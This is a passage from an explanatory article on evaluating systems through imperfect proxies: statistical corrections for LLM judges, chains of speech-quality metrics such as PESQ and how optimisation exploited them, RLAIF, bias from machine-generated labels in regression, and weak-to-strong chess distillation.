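If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true accuracy. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

For A this gives (0.58 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 60%, and for B it gives (0.63 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 55%. The correction has to use each system's own error rates. If a developer instead used 20%, the average of the two pass rates for wrong answers, for both systems, the results would be 54% for A and 61% for B. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would be larger than before the correction.

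*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating the error rates separately. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the average difference on the sample corrects the overall result:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 of B's answers and passes 63%. People check 200 of them and pass 110, while the judge passes 126 of the same 200. The human pass rate on those 200 is 8 percentage points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate for B is 55%. If people check a separate sample of answers for each system, the method is unbiased even if the judge is much more lenient towards one of them.

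The judge's verdicts reduce the standard error for B only slightly, from about 3.5 points with the human verdicts alone to about 3.1. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. With the best weight, the 200 human verdicts in this example give about as much precision as 320 would without the judge.

Another approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge verdicts most probable. With few human verdicts, this can produce implausible error rates, so the method keeps each rate within a range that the human-checked sample supports. For example, if people found 20 failures and the judge had caught 18 of them, the method would assume that the judge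 catches between about 78% and 94% of all failures.

The limits reduce random error in the estimate but introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside them. In experiments, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version with separate limits for verdicts at different confidence levels reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human verdicts were scarcest.

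### How many human labels a judge can save

Kim's formulas tell researchers how many human ratings they need. Let n be the number that would be enough without a judge, and R² the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores predict. However many answers the judge grades, the researchers will still need at least

n × (1 − R²)

human ratings. If n is 200 and R² is 0.7, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 answers graded by the judge, 65 human ratings are enough, so grading even more answers would save almost nothing. If R² is only 0.1, the judge can never save more than a tenth of the human ratings.

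Random error in the human ratings also limits how much a judge can reduce the number of ratings needed. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge could reduce that number by at most half.

A judge may also predict some ratings much better than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Researchers can then ask people to rate more of the answers whose ratings the judge predicts badly. In Kim's calculations, this saves up to 12.9% of the human ratings when R² is 0.8 for some answers and 0.1 for others, but barely 2% when it is 0.6 and 0.3. All these figures depend on an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the estimate is too high, the main study will collect too few human ratings.

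Dorner and colleagues study evaluation at the frontier, where the model under test may be better than any available judge. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. The judge grades each answer by comparing it with its own, so its verdict is correct whenever its own answer is. If the judge also answers 90% of the questions correctly, it makes 100 grading mistakes. At best, it fails all 100 of the model's wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. Half of the 200 answers it fails are then right, and its verdicts don't help people tell which.

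The variance that remains is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50, compared with 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 without the judge. People must therefore still supply 50/90 = 56% of the labels, a saving of 44%. At worst, the judge passes every answer and is still right about 90% of them, but saves no labels. A judge that made only 20 mistakes could save up to about 80%.

The limit of one half assumes the best possible pattern of mistakes, which real judges do not produce. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings smaller than this theoretical limit.

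## Speech quality scores and other chains of proxies

A judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts is two steps away from the people whose judgement it replaces, because GPT-4 itself stands in for human raters. Other chains of proxies are longer. A well-documented one comes from *speech enhancement*, the removal of noise from recordings of speech. It has four stages:

1. Listeners rate recordings, usually from 1 to 5. The average is a recording's *mean opinion score*.
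2. A formula called PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts that average.
3. A neural network learns to imitate PESQ.
4. Enhancement software learns to produce recordings that the network scores highly.

### From listeners to PESQ

PESQ compares a processed recording with a clean original. It matches their volume and timing, converts both into an approximation of what the ear picks up, and adds up the differences. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted it as a standard in 2001. The ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* describes a method for telephone handsets and the codecs that compress calls, and reports results from a 1999–2000 benchmark. Enhancement software based on neural networks came later and distorts speech in ways PESQ was not designed to penalise.

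PESQ nevertheless works fairly well on much of this software. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) compared its scores with listeners' ratings from two tests. The correlations were 0.73 to 0.80 in one test and 0.81 to 0.85 in the other, depending on the version of PESQ and the treatment of stereo sound. The ITU has acknowledged that one common version scores recordings about 0.8 points too low on average. Correcting this hardly changed the correlations, because the error is similar for every recording and so does not affect their ranking.

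The ITU withdrew PESQ in 2018 in favour of a successor, POLQA, but researchers kept using PESQ. Torcoli and colleagues found over 4,600 search results for PESQ from 2024, compared with just over 100 for POLQA.

### A network that imitates PESQ

Neural networks learn by following the slope of a score, and some of the steps in PESQ have no usable slope. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, therefore trained a network to predict PESQ. They then froze this network and gave speech enhancement software extra training to raise the predicted score. The software's true PESQ score rose from 2.47 to 2.57, and 15 listeners preferred the new recordings to those from before the extra training. With further training, however, the predicted score kept rising while the true score fell. The network had not been trained on recordings like those the software was now producing.

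Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, solved this problem by training the two in turn. After each round, they calculated the true PESQ scores of the software's latest recordings and retrained the network on them. The software's average PESQ score was 2.13, against 2.03 for the same software trained conventionally. Fifteen listeners again preferred its recordings, so at this stage the chain had produced better speech.

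*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), an improved version, also retrains the network on recordings from earlier rounds so that it does not forget them. Using a fifth of these recordings instead of none raised the software's PESQ score from 2.82 to 3.05. A further change raised it to 3.15, higher than the 12 other methods in the comparison. The paper includes no listening test.

Retraining the network corrects its departures from PESQ, but not PESQ's departures from listeners. Strauss, Torcoli and Edler (2022), in *Improved Normalizing Flow-Based Speech Enhancement using an All-pole Gammatone Filterbank*, tested MetricGAN+ and four other systems on 20 listeners:

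| System | PESQ | Listeners' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MetricGAN+ | 3.13 | 4th |
| CDiffuSE | 2.52 | 3rd |
| SE-Flow | 2.41 | 2nd |
| SE-Flow-APG | 2.05 | 1st |
| SE-Flow-Mel | 1.63 | 5th |

The two rankings are exact opposites, except that the same system came last on both. The system listeners rated highest scored barely higher on PESQ than the unprocessed noisy recordings, which scored 1.97. Torcoli and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.28 between PESQ and the listeners' ratings in this test.

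The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetricGAN+. Strauss and coauthors built three of the five systems themselves, and their listeners were colleagues who heard only eight recordings, all from the noisiest conditions. They also adjusted the recordings so that the same amount of noise remained in each, which removed any advantage from suppressing more noise. But they noticed that MetricGAN+ had altered the sound of the voices, and PESQ evidently did not penalise this enough.

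### High scores for bad recordings

In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained enhancement software directly on PESQ, slightly modified to have usable gradients, instead of on a network that imitates it. The resulting system had a PESQ score of 3.82 on a standard test set, which would have counted as the best result. Ten audio experts rated it worst, below the unprocessed noisy recordings. The experts preferred the same software trained to minimise squared error, which scored 2.78.

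PESQ could therefore be exploited even if a network imitated it without error. Its successor, POLQA, did detect the problem, scoring the PESQetarian's output at 1.46 and the noisy recordings at 3.11.

In a related experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues trained the software to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible. The software learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. PESQ matches the volume of the two recordings before comparing them, and the click skews this adjustment, so PESQ underestimates the differences that follow. The click itself isn't counted as a difference because the next step multiplies the first sample of the recording by zero. Adding such a click to noisy recordings, with no other change, raised their average score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard at the time.

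A more robust estimate of volume made PESQ almost immune to the click. Scores from the repaired version correlated at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ scores on the test set, although only ordinary PESQ could be exploited with the click. Agreement on ordinary recordings is therefore weak evidence of how a measure will behave once software is trained to exploit it. The repair also failed to prevent other exploits, including the high-pitched artefacts that the PESQetarian had learned to produce.

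### Predictors trained on listeners' ratings

Newer predictors shorten the chain by learning directly from listeners' ratings, and they need no clean original. Common examples are DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) found that UTMOS and SCOREQ agreed best with listeners' ratings of the competing systems, while DNSMOS agreed less well.

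Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested whether raising these scores improves the speech. They took the output of seven systems from the 2026 competition and altered each recording slightly to increase the average of all four scores. A gentle alteration raised NISQA from 3.11 to 4.42 and DNSMOS from 2.96 to 3.45 for the system that had won the competition's listening test. But a fifth predictor's score, which they had not optimised, changed by at most 0.03 for any system.

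Eleven listeners heard no improvement in a test using ten recordings. On average, they rated the altered versions slightly lower than the originals, but the differences were not significant. Further statistical tests ruled out changes larger than 1.8 to 4.3 points out of 100, depending on the version. For comparison, two of the real systems differed by 8.5 points. The alterations could still change the competition's results, for example by moving one system from fifth place to third. Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organisers keep their predictors secret, and that nobody evaluate a system with a predictor used to optimise it.

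Combining measures can help if they capture different things. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) trained a system on the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and how accurately speech-recognition software transcribed the words. Listeners preferred it to systems trained on any one of the three.

Predictors also differ in how easily software can exploit them. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) altered recordings by a fixed amount and counted how often a predictor's score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure got worse. This happened for 90% of recordings with NISQA, 21% with SSL-MOS, 14% with DNSMOS and 6% with UTMOS.

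They then trained enhancement software to raise its SSL-MOS score, which rose by 0.26 while PESQ fell by 0.23. NISQA and UTMOS also rose, so quality would have seemed to improve to a developer who checked with either one. Retraining SSL-MOS to give altered recordings lower scores cut the loss in PESQ to 0.03, but it also reduced the predictor's rank correlation with listeners' ratings on unfamiliar material from 0.73 to 0.64. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so the evidence that quality fell comes from PESQ and similar formulas.

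### How correlations combine along a chain

Suppose PESQ correlates with listeners' ratings at 0.8, a network correlates with PESQ at 0.8, and a smaller network trained to imitate the first correlates with the first at 0.8. If the errors at each link are unrelated to everything earlier in the chain, the correlations multiply, and the smaller network correlates with listeners' ratings at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

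If the errors may be related, the worst-case correlation is much lower. As before, each correlation is the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees, so two links can add up to 74 degrees, which still guarantees a correlation of at least 0.28. Three links can add up to 111 degrees, or a correlation of −0.35, so the last measure could tend to rank bad recordings above good ones. To guarantee a positive correlation, the angles must total less than 90 degrees, which requires each of three equal links to be above 0.87, or each of five above 0.95.

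Where the result falls within these limits depends on what happens to earlier errors. In each row below, PESQ correlates with listeners' ratings at 0.8 and the network correlates with PESQ at 0.8:

| What the network learns | Its correlation with listeners' ratings |
|---|---|
| Only the quality that listeners hear, and none of PESQ's errors | 1.00 |
| Quality and PESQ's errors in the same proportion as PESQ, plus unrelated errors of its own | 0.64 |
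| PESQ's errors much more than quality | 0.28 |

As with any imitating model, the result depends on how easily the network can learn PESQ's errors.

These calculations assume a fixed collection of recordings. Training software to raise a score changes the collection and may change the correlations. PESQ correlated with listeners' ratings at about 0.8 in Torcoli and colleagues' two main tests, but at 0.28 in the test that included MetricGAN+, which is trained to raise PESQ scores. Multiplying correlations measured on ordinary recordings therefore cannot predict how well a chain of proxies will track listeners' ratings after optimisation.

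### Preference labels from an AI

Chatbot developers can build a similar chain through *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which a language model, instead of people, makes the comparisons that a reward model learns from. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared this chain with one that began with human comparisons.

For summaries of online posts, the AI's choices matched human choices in 78% of pairs. A reward model trained on the AI's choices matched human choices in about 74% of pairs, compared with 79% for one trained on human choices. Yet human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-labelled chain to those of the original model 71% of the time, almost the same as the 73% for the human-labelled chain. When evaluators compared the two chains' summaries directly, neither chain had an advantage.

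In a task about avoiding harmful replies, evaluators judged 88% of the AI-labelled chain's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled chain and 64% for the original model. A reward model's agreement with human choices was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the chatbot it trained. One possible reason is that the human choices also contained errors.

This is stronger evidence than agreement with the AI's labels would be, because humans evaluated the final summaries. But evaluators can share a bias with the labels. Both chains produced longer summaries than the original model did, and a preference for length could explain some of their success. More optimisation might also have changed the result. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a model also supplied the labels, heavy optimisation eventually lowered the scores that the labelling model itself gave.

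### Predicted labels in later analysis

Researchers in economics and other social sciences increasingly use classifiers to create variables for statistical analysis. In this chain, human labels stand in for a construct, a classifier is trained on those labels, and researchers use the classifier's labels to estimate an effect. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn that the classifier's errors are unlikely to be purely random and can carry over into the estimate.

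Even a very accurate classifier can make an effect look much smaller than it is. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 online comments contain threats, and threats attract 10 more replies on average than other comments. A classifier finds 800 of the threats and wrongly flags 495 of the other 99,000 comments, so it labels 99.3% of all comments correctly. But only 62% of the comments it flags are threats. If its errors are unrelated to the number of replies, the estimated effect is about 6.2 replies instead of 10. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites a proof that error rates below 1% can bias estimates substantially.

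Classification errors that are related to the outcome can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose 40 of 100 rude comments (40%) get a reply, compared with 270 of 900 polite ones (30%). A classifier tends to miss sarcasm, which attracts replies, so it detects only 20 of the 40 rude comments that got a reply but 54 of the 60 that did not. Of the 74 comments it flags, 20 have a reply (27%), compared with 290 of the other 926 (31%), so rudeness appears to discourage replies. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) produced a reversal of this kind in a simulation.

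The simplest correction uses a sample in which people have checked the classifier's labels. In the example about threats, 62% of flagged comments and 0.2% of the others in such a sample would be threats. Dividing the estimated effect by the difference between these shares gives 6.2/0.616 ≈ 10, the true effect. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) derives formulas that correct both estimates and confidence intervals. They are easy to apply to large datasets, but each covers only a particular kind of analysis. As an alternative, the paper estimates the labelling model and the later analysis together.

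In another method, MC-SIMEX, the researcher adds more errors to the labels, tracks how the estimated effect changes as the errors increase, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the effect with no errors. *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering* (2019) adapted this method to studies of how long patients survive. The adapted method worked on simulated data but takes a lot of computing. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* addresses cases where researchers have no large sample containing both the true labels and all the other variables. It draws on the statistical bootstrap, which estimates bias by repeatedly resampling the data.

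Correcting for shrinkage is not enough when the errors are related to the outcome. In the example about rude comments, the simple division would still give a negative effect. In the simulation with a reversed effect, four methods were tested, and only multiple imputation and a maximum-likelihood adjustment approached the true value as the data grew. Both take the outcome into account when correcting the labels. Adding more machine-labelled cases helped less than one might expect, because the classifier was inaccurate and biased.

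Like the corrections for language-model judges, methods that rely on hand-checked labels treat those labels as correct. They can correct for a classifier's disagreement with the human labels, but not for any failure of those labels to capture the construct. For the second problem, Dell and Rambachan recommend checking what a measure correlates with, what it predicts and what it is distinct from.

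### Students that become teachers

A chain can also improve at every link. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a series of language models on chess puzzles, with each student becoming the teacher of a larger one. The first teacher had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, and the last student had 14 billion parameters.

They also used outside information in the form of puzzles with known solutions. With these, they trained a small network, called a *trust function*, to estimate from a teacher's internal activations whether its answer was right. Each student then learned only from the answers with the highest estimates. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that the largest student solved:

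| How the largest student learned | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| Through the chain | 39.1 | 48.2 |

The same model solved 40.0% when it learned from correct solutions to an equal number of randomly chosen puzzles. Without the filter, the chain scored 1.0 point higher than direct teaching. The filter improved direct teaching by 6.0 points, and using the chain with the filter added another 4.1 points.

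The filter helped mainly by finding the answers that a weak teacher had got right. About 95% of the answers it kept from the first teacher matched the official solutions. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the other 5% with the official solutions, the largest student's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess program rated many of the replaced moves as stronger than the official ones, so the filter had sometimes corrected errors in its own training labels.

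The choice of puzzles also mattered. The student scored 43.6% when trained on correct solutions to the filter's puzzles, compared with 40.0% for correct solutions to random ones. The filter's preference for easy puzzles does not explain its success with the largest student, because unfiltered answers to equally easy puzzles produced a score of only 35.9%.

This took considerable outside information. The first teacher needed 10,000 solved puzzles before it could reliably produce valid moves. In a separate test by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the filter gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one 76% of the time after training on 100 solved puzzles, 84% after 1,000 and 96% after 50,000.

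The information also had to come from a similar task. A filter trained on chess scored 56% on general-knowledge questions, little better than chance, whereas one trained on one set of multiple-choice questions scored 92% on other sets. Filtering also didn't always make up for a weak teacher. The largest student in another model family, OLMo2, solved 41.5% of the chess puzzles after learning from filtered answers and 54.5% after learning from correct solutions.
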